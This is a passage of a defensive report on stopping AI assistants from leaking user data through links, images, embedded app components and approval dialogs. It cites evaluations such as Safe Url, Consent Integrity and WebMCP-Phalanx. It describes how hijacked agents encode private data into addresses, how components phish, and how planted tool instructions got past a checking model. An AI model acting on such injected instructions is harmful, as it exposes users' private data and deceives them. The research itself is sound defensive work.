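A host can also allow outside images but require a click to load each one, as Anthropic did in its 2023 fix for Claude. No data leaves through an image until the user clicks. However, a user who clicks "Show Image" wants to see the picture and has little reason to check its address.

Requiring the user to click a link also fails as a safeguard if another program opens the address first. Messaging apps do this when they fetch a link preview, as PromptArmor found with OpenClaw in Telegram. Willison (2024) reports Rehberger's remedy for Slack, where an app can turn off previews for the messages it posts.

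### Restricting the sites

A developer can use a content security policy to allow images from some sites and block the rest. Under W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the web, the browser checks the address against the policy's list of permitted sources before requesting an image. If nothing matches, the browser does not send the request. The developer can list a whole domain or a single file, or permit no images at all.

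The browser applies the policy to every image on the page, so it covers new features even if their developers forgot about image leaks. The browser can also report blocked requests to the developer. A vendor could use these reports to detect attempted leaks that would otherwise leave no trace on its servers, but the reports would not include leaks through permitted sites.

W3C recommends a content security policy as an extra layer of defence, not as a replacement for checking what goes into a page. An assistant's host should therefore still clean the model's output. The policy's list of permitted sites controls where an image comes from, but an image address on a permitted site can still contain private data.

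An image policy also has no effect on links that people click. CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, a reference page, describes a proposed addition that would have limited where a page's links could lead. The working group never agreed on how it should handle redirects or moves between sites, and dropped it in September 2022. No browser shipped it and nothing has replaced it, so a host that wants to restrict clicked links must do so in its own software.

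Tools that fetch pages can have similar lists. Developers who use Anthropic's web fetch tool can list the only domains it may open, or the domains it must avoid. Permitting a domain also permits all its subdomains, so a developer has to know what the owner runs on them.

OpenAI considered lists of trusted domains for ChatGPT and judged them insufficient for two reasons. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a check of only the first domain can approve a link that leads to an unchecked site. Second, people use far more of the web than any list of well-known sites can cover, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms. OpenAI argues that these teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

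The cases of Agentforce and Superhuman add another reason, because their lists permitted an expired domain and a site where strangers could collect data.

These objections are strongest for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, whose users expect to reach most of the web. A short list of permitted sites suits a narrow product. For example, a company's internal assistant that needs only the company's own site and two suppliers' catalogues would rarely show a warning, and its developer can examine all three sites. Willison considers a list of permitted domains "a much stronger mechanism" than the other limits on Anthropic's tool, provided that none of the domains can pass data to an attacker.

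Google's Chrome browser tries to choose which sites to allow for each task instead of using a fixed list. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of sites for Gemini's browsing agent. The agent may only read pages in one set, but may also click and type on pages in the other. An agent buying ingredients might read a recipe site but type only on the supermarket's. Data from the sites the agent can read can go only to sites where it may act, which limits where a compromised agent could send that data.

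The browser can enforce these sets reliably, but a component of Chrome still has to decide which sites belong to a task. That component does not see untrusted web content, so content from a hostile page cannot reach it directly, but it could still misjudge which sites are relevant. Parker says that the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act, and that Google would tune the system to reduce unnecessary friction.

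### Checking a site's reputation

Reputation checks permit every site except those with a bad record, while an allow-list permits only the sites on it. Google checks links in Gemini's answers against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. If Gemini summarizes an email that contains an unsafe link, the summary shows "suspicious link removed" in place of the link.

Removing suspicious links inconveniences users very little, since most links work normally. It also protects people who would ignore a warning. If Google removes a safe link by mistake, the user can still look for it in the original email.

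As Checkmarx objected, an attacker can use a site that nobody has yet identified. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google shortens the time an attacker has to do this. Google manages its link rules from a central system, where staff can block a new pattern by changing a setting. This is faster than retraining a model, but someone must first discover the attack.

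This cleaning of links does not meet Microsoft's definition of a deterministic defence, which must guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The reputation check lets a new malicious site through every time until Google lists it. Gavish classes the cleaning as deterministic, which is accurate in the sense that the software follows a fixed rule.

### OpenAI's Safe Url

A site's reputation is not evidence of what a particular address contains. OpenAI's Safe Url check is therefore applied to the exact address, on the principle that an address that was already public, independently of any user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private data.

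The check, which OpenAI described in January 2026, works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or image automatically, the system compares the full address with those in this index.
3. If the address matches one in the index, ChatGPT loads it without asking.
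4. If there is no match, the system either tells ChatGPT to try a different website or shows the user a warning before anything opens.

The check depends on keeping the index separate from conversations. Suppose a steered model writes a client's name and diagnosis into a new address. The crawler has no access to the conversation and no public page contains that address, so it matches nothing in the index. If the index also collected addresses from users' chats, it might include this one, and the check would then approve it the next time.

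The warning, headed "Check this link is safe", says that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with another site. It shows the address, so the user can check it for private information, and offers buttons to copy or open the link. Someone who sees their own city in the address of a car search can easily decide whether to send it. But many ordinary addresses are long strings of codes that few people could interpret.

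Sending ChatGPT to another website is safer than showing a warning, because the studies of compromised assistants found that people often overlook warnings. But the user then doesn't get the original page, which may be the only one with the answer. OpenAI uses both, and a warning makes more sense when the user is present and has asked for that specific page.

Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research. ChatGPT also asks for approval before a user visits certain links in its answers, so Safe Url deals with some of the one-click leaks that Google declined to treat as a security bug.

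OpenAI's paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, gives the technical details. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger welcomes the paper's openness. As he understands it, an address the user enters in a message also counts as safe for the rest of that chat. This exception is sensible because the user already knows the address and probably wants ChatGPT to open it.

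The main drawback is that harmless addresses missing from the index trigger false alarms. A page published a few minutes ago may not be in the index yet, and a document behind a login should never be in it. Some websites ask OpenAI not to index them, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT then asks users to confirm every link to those sites. A user opening articles from a newspaper that has opted out would see a warning for each one, even if it is public.

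OpenAI's post does not report how often addresses match or how often people open a link despite the warning, and both affect how well the check protects users. Suppose a user encounters 1,000 links, 50 of them have no match, and one of those 50 is a real leak. The check flags the leak, but the other 49 warnings are false, and the user may have stopped reading warnings by the time the real one appears. OpenAI argues that false alarms train people to click through warnings. This applies to its own check too, though a large index should produce far fewer false alarms than a short list of domains.

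### Anthropic's rule for its fetch tool

Anthropic also checks where an exact address came from, but it uses the conversation instead of an index of the web. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*, the tool may open an address only if it has already appeared in a user's message, in results from the developer's own tools, or in earlier search or fetch results. If Claude composes a new address, the tool returns an error without showing the user a warning or a choice.

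Since the fix that followed Ayush Paul's report in July 2026, Willison (2026) notes, links inside fetched pages no longer count.

This rule handles new and obscure pages better than an index does, because a user can type an address that no crawler has found. But Claude cannot use the tool to open a search page by writing the search terms into the page's address. Since July, it also cannot follow an article's link to the original study unless the study's address appears elsewhere, such as in search results.

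The rule also depends on correctly recording who supplied an address. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that developers often combine outside text with the user's message before sending it to Claude. An address in that message may therefore come from a stranger. The rule also accepts addresses in results from the developer's own tools, so in a mail assistant it could permit a link from a stranger's email. Claude could not have added the user's secrets to that link, but opening it would add the stranger's web page, and any instructions on it, to the context.

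Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. It advises developers to use the tool only in trusted settings or with data that is not sensitive, and to consider disabling it if leaks are a concern. Developers can limit the number of pages Claude fetches per request, but there is no limit by default. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which would prevent a long document from being leaked in a single address, but not a password.

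Chrome's rule is closer to OpenAI's. Parker says a deterministic check restricts addresses the model generates to "known, public URLs". Chrome also applies its limits on sites, so an address that passes one check can still fail the other.

Anthropic's fetch rule controls only what its tool opens. It does not apply to links in Claude's written answers, which open in the user's browser.

### Three harmless links

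For example, a user who lives in London is looking for a used car and has typed the address of a small local dealer's page. The assistant finds a newspaper article about inspecting used cars. It also builds an address that searches a car-sales site for cars in London, similar to one in OpenAI's help page on links.

None of the three is an attack. The table shows what happens to each under the rules, assuming the newspaper and the car-sales site are well known and the dealer is not.

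| Rule | Newspaper article | Dealer's page, typed by the user | Search address containing "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | Shown, but not clickable | Shown, but not clickable | Shown, but not clickable |
| No outside images | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Click required | Opens after a click | Opens after a click | Opens after a click and sends the city |
| List of well-known domains | Permitted | Blocked, or the user is asked | Permitted, and sends the city |
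| Reputation check | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, and sends the city |
| OpenAI's Safe Url | Permitted if indexed, otherwise unverified | Permitted in that chat | Unverified unless already indexed, so ChatGPT asks or tries another site |
| Anthropic's fetch tool | Permitted if it came from a search | Permitted | Blocked |

The domain list wrongly excludes the dealer's page, which the user chose and wants to see. The dealer is too small to be on a list of well-known sites. Both exact-address checks avoid this mistake because they consider where the address came from.

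A domain list and a reputation check both allow the search address, because neither checks the word at the end. They would also allow an address on the same site that ended with the user's medical condition. Safe Url and Anthropic's rule treat both addresses as suspect because the model wrote them, and neither distinguishes a harmless city name from a diagnosis.

OpenAI's response is more useful for this link, because the user wants cars in London and can approve the search after seeing the word in the address. Anthropic's tool would refuse, so Claude would have to find the listings through its search tool. But if an agent were working overnight with nobody to answer a question, refusing would be safer.

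If the newspaper article included a photograph, Gemini would not display it from the newspaper's server, but Safe Url would load it if the index already contained the photograph's exact address. OpenAI's rule therefore lets answers include more external images than Google's does, but it depends on maintaining a good index, whereas a host can leave out every external image without knowing anything about the sites.

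### What these rules leave open

Safe Url addresses only the quiet leak of a user's data through a web address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or that the site will not try to manipulate the visitor. A phishing page can be public, so its address could be in the index. Google's reputation check is more useful against phishing pages because it looks for dangerous destinations, so an assistant needs both checks.

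Small leaks also remain possible, and even a small leak could give away a password. Rehberger, who first reported the flaw in ChatGPT, writes on Embrace The Red that the new check makes attacks more complex but does not solve the problem, and that OpenAI acknowledges a remaining weakness in its paper. Rehberger suggests further limits on repeated requests that would make leaks harder, but does not claim they would prevent all leaks.

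Other tools can send data without a link or image. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can write to a public code repository. A rule about displayed links would not stop the assistant from publishing a secret there, so the host needs a separate limit on the repository tool.

These rules do little against a false message that contains no link. In the Gmail attack that Figueroa described, the summary gave a false password warning and a telephone number. It contained no image to remove or web address to compare with an index. Even under the strictest rule, plain text only, the warning would have appeared in full. A host could delete every telephone number, but people often ask for a summary to find the number of a hotel or a doctor.

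Google's defence against such messages has to work before the model writes its answer. Google says in its guidance for administrators that Gemini checks emails and files for malicious instructions and leaves out those it finds suspicious. The user then sees the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons". This can stop a planted telephone number if the check detects the instruction. If the check wrongly excludes a genuine email, the summary will be incomplete, and the notice does not identify which email is missing. The check would not catch false bank details that come without a planted instruction.

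## Isolating interactive components and asking for approval

A form or dashboard inside a chat is harder to control than a link or an image, because it is a small program that responds to the user. If an outside developer wrote the program, the host has to run unfamiliar code next to a private conversation.

Outside developers can now add such components to several assistants through MCP Apps, the standard that lets a tool supply its own web-page interface. Anthropic, OpenAI and the creators of an earlier community project, MCP-UI, proposed it in November 2025, and it became an official extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in January 2026. The MCP project's launch announcement describes a sales dashboard that users can filter by region, a form whose options change with earlier answers, and a contract viewer with buttons for approving clauses. Claude supported the standard at launch,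 and ChatGPT began adding support the same week.

### How a component reaches the chat

Suppose a travel company offers hotel bookings through MCP. Its server, the program that provides its tools, indicates to the host which tools come with an interactive component. When the model calls the booking tool, the host fetches the component, an ordinary web page with code in it, and displays it in the conversation. The host passes the list of available rooms to the component, and the user clicks on one. The component can send the host requests to call another of the company's tools, post a message in the conversation or open a link.

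The official specification, Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, separates what a host must do from what it should or may do.

| Safeguard | Mandatory for the host | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed frame | Display every component in one, with a second frame from a different site if the host is itself a web page | Show clearly where the component begins and ends |
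| Template declared in advance | Fetch the template that the tool's description names | Review it before use |
| Structured messages | Communicate with the component only through them | Log them for security review |
| Consent for tool calls | Refuse calls to tools that the developer has closed to components | Ask the user to approve other calls |
| Network access | Block every domain that the developer has not declared | Warn the user about outside connections, or block more of them |

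A sandboxed frame is an area of a web page whose code cannot read or change the page around it. *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes* (Barthelet, 2026) explains why ChatGPT and Claude put one frame inside another. If ChatGPT placed a component's page directly into an ordinary frame, the browser would treat the component as part of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's content security policy would then block the component's code, and a looser policy would let that code read data that ChatGPT stores in the browser. A strict sandbox prevents the code from reading that data but also stops the component from storing its own. The host therefore loads an outer frame from a separate domain, at an address unique to the app, and puts the component in a second frame inside it. This gives each app its own storage, separate from that of ChatGPT's page and other apps.

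Developers have to declare a component's page as a template before any tool call, so the host can inspect it when the user first connects the tool. This inspection can't cover the data that the server adds to the template later. A later draft by Salomon and colleagues lets the server attach new network settings when the host fetches the template, and these override the settings the server listed at the start. A host that reviews components should therefore check the settings it is about to apply.

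The component cannot act on the host directly. It sends messages in a fixed format, which the host can check, record or refuse. A log helps investigators after an incident, but the host must also block suspicious requests to prevent one.

Consent is the least certain of the safeguards. The launch announcement lists it as something hosts "can require", and the specification also leaves it to the host. For the same "Book" button, one host could ask for confirmation while another books the room at once, and both would be following the standard.

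The network rule is much firmer. A component whose developer declares no domains can make no outside connections, and a host may tighten the developer's list of domains but never loosen it. This prevents an image from carrying private data to a site the developer did not choose. However, a dishonest travel company can include its own site in the list. Even if the list is empty, the component may send data to the company's server in a tool call. The rule limits which other parties can receive data, but users still have to trust the developer.

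ChatGPT applies the same general design. According to OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for developers, components cannot use the browser's alert boxes, confirmation boxes or clipboard functions. They also cannot embed other pages in frames unless the developer names the sites. An embedded page follows its own policy and is not restricted by the component's domain lists. OpenAI tells developers to include embedded pages in their security review.

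When a component asks to open an ordinary link, the host is what opens it, so the host could also apply a check like OpenAI's Safe Url to such requests.

### What a contained form can still do

Suppose the hotel form has a field for the user's email password. The frame isolates the form's code from the conversation as designed, but the user still types in the password, and the component sends it to the company's server in a permitted tool call.

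Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that developers can reserve some tools for the interactive component and hide them from the model, and it suggests doing so for refresh buttons and form submissions. This keeps clutter out of the model's context, but a model trained to recognise phishing may never see the component's tool calls, so it can't flag them. The host does see them, because every message passes through it.

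Salomon and colleagues include phishing in their list of threats and acknowledge that a component "can still display misleading content". They propose that hosts clearly mark the component's boundary. But the standard also allows hosts to give components the same colours and fonts as the chat, and developers to request that a component have no visible border. These options make the conversation look tidier but make it harder for users to tell whether the host or the component is asking for a password.

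A clear border helps only people who notice it and know what it means. In HAT-Lab, people missed most attacks even with a reminder beside every answer.

It might work better for hosts to tell users that a legitimate component should rarely need to ask for a password. OpenAI tells developers to link outside accounts through OAuth, which has the user log in on the service's own page so that the developer never receives the password. This warning would not protect card numbers or home addresses, which a real hotel may need.

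A contained component can also influence the model. Under the later draft of the specification, hosts may ask for consent before a component posts a message in the conversation and may show the user what a component adds to the model's context, but neither is required. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which analysed the code of 806 components for ChatGPT apps, describes good reasons for letting components post messages. For example, a travel app might ask the model to summarise the itinerary so far. But the message enters a context that other apps share, so a hostile developer can use it for prompt injection without breaking out of the frame. A host can make this easier to spot by labelling each message with the name of the component that sent it.

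### Free code or checked parts

A model can also create an interface during the conversation. If it writes the code freely, it can build almost anything, but nobody reviews the result before the user sees it. An attacker who steers the model can then influence the code as well as the text.

*Portal UX Agent* (Li, Jiang and Selvaraj, 2025) proposes an alternative called bounded generation. The model turns a request into a plan that names a layout and its components. A schema lists the permitted layouts, components and settings, and the system rejects or repairs any plan that doesn't follow it. A separate program, the renderer, then turns the plan into an interface, using only components from a vetted library and running no code from the model. Google's A2UI works in a similar way.

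The three Microsoft researchers tested their system on dashboards, boards and other portal pages. It had a mean score of 4.42, apparently out of 5, in ratings made partly by a language model. They report that free-form code failed more often, for instance by producing malformed pages, but give no failure rates. They also argue that a fixed library gives attackers fewer opportunities. This is plausible, since the model cannot add new code, but they did not test any attacks.

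Bounded generation produces less varied output. The system sometimes replaced a specialised chart with a generic one or left out small pieces of explanatory text. These are minor faults in a dashboard, but in a payment form the missing text might state a fee. Somebody also has to build the library and extend it whenever users need something new.

Checked components can still display deceptive content. If the model can write a field's label, a compromised assistant can ask for a password through a checked text box. The library's owner could reduce this risk by setting the labels of sensitive fields in advance or leaving those fields out. A host that accepts arbitrary code has no comparable control and must rely on the frame and the network rules.

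A bank or a clinic can probably accept the loss of variety, because its forms are mostly predictable. Someone exploring scientific data may need a chart that no library contains. In that case, it is reasonable to let the model write its own code and run it in a sandboxed frame with no network access and no tools, because the chart only has to display data.

### What an approval dialog has to show

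Many hosts use an approval dialog to let the user decide whether a particular email should be sent, since frames and component libraries do not address this.

An attacker might steer the mail assistant into sending a client list to a stranger. If the model writes the approval dialog, the text may describe the email as a routine reply, and even a careful user would have no reason to refuse. The user can rely on the dialog to show the real action only if the model has no part in writing or drawing it. The host can instead build the dialog from the tool call, so that the user sees the stranger's address and the attached file.

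*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) treats the model as untrusted whenever a person confirms an action, because otherwise whoever steers the model would also supply the evidence the person uses to decide. The paper also considers hostile web forms on which an agent does what its user asked, but the money or data goes to the attacker. An accurate summary of the user's request would not reveal this, so the confirmation dialog has to show where the money or data is going.

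Researchers have demonstrated misleading approval dialogs in real products. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, notes that the vendors told about the problem considered it outside their threat models, and concludes that the field has no agreed standard for what an approval should guarantee.

### Consent Integrity

Weng proposes such a standard under the name Consent Integrity. It adapts an idea from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that people use to approve cryptocurrency payments. A wallet shows the payment on its own screen, so malicious software on the computer cannot change what the owner sees. For an AI agent, the standard has four conditions:

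- A trusted program works out what the action does from the action itself, and shows the person that.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as an outside destination, access to stored passwords or an irreversible deletion.
- The agent cannot draw on the dialog, cover it or answer it.
- The approval is valid for that exact action and no other.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A payment has an amount and a recipient, but a coding agent's action may be a command that few people can read, or a program whose effects no analysis can fully predict. Weng therefore sets a weaker goal that a real system could meet. The trusted program must report every danger it can identify, label anything it cannot classify "uninspectable", and never present a dangerous action as safe.

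The proposed mechanism is a mediator between the agent and the computer. It intercepts each command, undoes any encoding that hides the command's meaning, and reads the scripts that the command would run. It also tracks where files came from, so that it does not mistake a program downloaded from the internet for the user's own. If the mediator finds a danger or cannot classify the command, it asks the user for approval. If the user approves, it computes a fingerprint of the command and refuses to run anything with a different fingerprint.

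Weng built the analysis, the description and the fingerprint check in about 500 lines of code. The prototype does not intercept a live agent's commands or provide a protected channel for showing the dialog. The guarantee depends on both, but Weng assumes them. An agent that could bypass the mediator could run commands without approval.

Weng evaluated the analysis with two public catalogues compiled by others. Weng took 1,330 harmful commands from one, which lists ways to misuse ordinary programs. The other has 28,798 examples of normal use. The share of normal commands in the first row is 100% minus Weng's other two figures.

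| Result | Harmful commands | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that says "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

All the harmful commands that passed without a prompt used programs on the mediator's trust list, which exempts familiar programs unless the analysis finds a danger. A shorter list would let fewer harmful commands through but interrupt more normal work. Weng concludes that a mediator of this kind can adjust this trade-off but cannot avoid it. Improving the analysis helps somewhat. Recognising more kinds of dangerous file access had cut the share of harmful commands it missed from 15.0% to 10.0%.

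The 10.0% figure probably overstates the danger. Of the 133 commands that passed, 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight did harmless things such as creating a folder. Another 19 wrote files that could do damage only if a later command used them, and Weng intends the mediator to catch that later step. Weng describes the remaining 21, or 1.6% of the total, as real misses.

Users may also see fewer approval prompts in practice. The catalogue of normal use covers 6,503 tools, many of which a typical programmer may never run, and it counts a rare command the same as one used fifty times a day. Familiar programs, which are more likely to be on the trust list, would make up more of the commands in a real session, though Weng did not test this.

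The content of the prompts is a bigger concern. About two-thirds of the prompts for harmful commands contained only a message that the mediator could not inspect the command. Normal commands produced that message even more often, so it barely helps the user tell the two apart. Prompts that describe a specific danger are much more useful, because they were over three times as common for harmful commands as for normal ones. That ratio is only a rough guide, though, since the two catalogues cover different programs.

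Approval requests from a mail assistant are easier to present clearly than those from a coding agent. A call to the mail assistant's sending tool has named fields for the recipient, the text and the attachments, which the host can show without decoding. Coding agents need the elaborate analysis because they can run almost any command. A developer who gives an agent a few narrow tools instead of a general command line therefore also makes its approval dialogs easier to understand.

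Weng did not study whether people understand an accurate dialog. Such a dialog stops the model from misrepresenting the action, but a user who already believes the false bank details in an assistant's summary could see the attacker's account number in the dialog and still approve the payment.

### Saving prompts for the highest risk

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, try to avoid constant interruptions by asking the user only about the riskiest cases. Their design is for WebMCP, the standard that lets websites offer tools to visiting agents. The browser gives each tool one of three labels:

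- **Green** tools have a verified origin and behave as their developer declared. The agent can use them directly.
- **Yellow** tools have a verified origin but can change something on the page. A language model checks them first.
- **Red** tools have no legitimate origin, or the browser has caught them doing something undeclared. The system isolates or blocks them, and only at this level may it ask the user.

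The checking model has no permission to call tools, so text that deceives it cannot make it act. A second model, which has that permission, receives only text that has passed the check. The researchers made 80 attempts to plant instructions in tool descriptions and 80 in tool results, at four levels of defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
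|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels and automatic removal of the text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels and a checking model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The checking model made a large difference, but the labels alone made almost none. A label depends on a tool's origin and behaviour, not on its text, and any script on a page, including one from an advertising company, receives a valid credential when it registers a tool. A hostile tool can therefore get a trusted label. Because prompts are reserved for red cases, the user would never see one about that tool.

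If a tool claims only to read data but then contacts an outside server, the browser downgrades it to red, but the first leak may already have happened by then.

With the full defence, agents completed 56 of 80 tasks, compared with 61 of 80 when there was no attack. Lee and colleagues treat this as no real loss in performance because the difference is not statistically significant. But with 80 runs in each group, the results are also compatible with a drop of up to about 20 percentage points.

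The defence did much worse against an attacker who knew the checking model's instructions and could see which attempts succeeded. This attacker got past it in 15 of 16 cases, typically after a single rewrite. The researchers recommend holding every tool call until the system has checked all the information the agent can see about the tool, including its name. They did not test this fix or evaluate the dialog that asks the user for consent.

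Another of their experiments shows why that dialog should come from the browser and not from the model. A tool on one page planted a false claim that the user needed to make a bank transfer. When the agent moved to another page, the browser removed the tool, but the claim stayed in the conversation. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 80% when the browser left the tool in place. In some of the other runs, the agent stopped and asked the user to confirm the invented transfer, which would have looked to the user like a safety check. When the system also stopped trusting text from the removed tool, the attack never succeeded and the agent completed every task.

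An approval prompt can also depend on what an action would do, regardless of how the tool is rated. In its guide, OpenAI asks developers to require a person's confirmation for operations that cannot be undone. A large payment through a trusted (green) tool would then still need approval, while a suspicious tool that only changes the colour of a chart would not trigger a prompt. This seems a better use of the user's attention than prompting on suspicion alone, because even a good classifier will sometimes rate a dangerous tool as safe. The host can also write clear dialogs in advance for a short list of actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.
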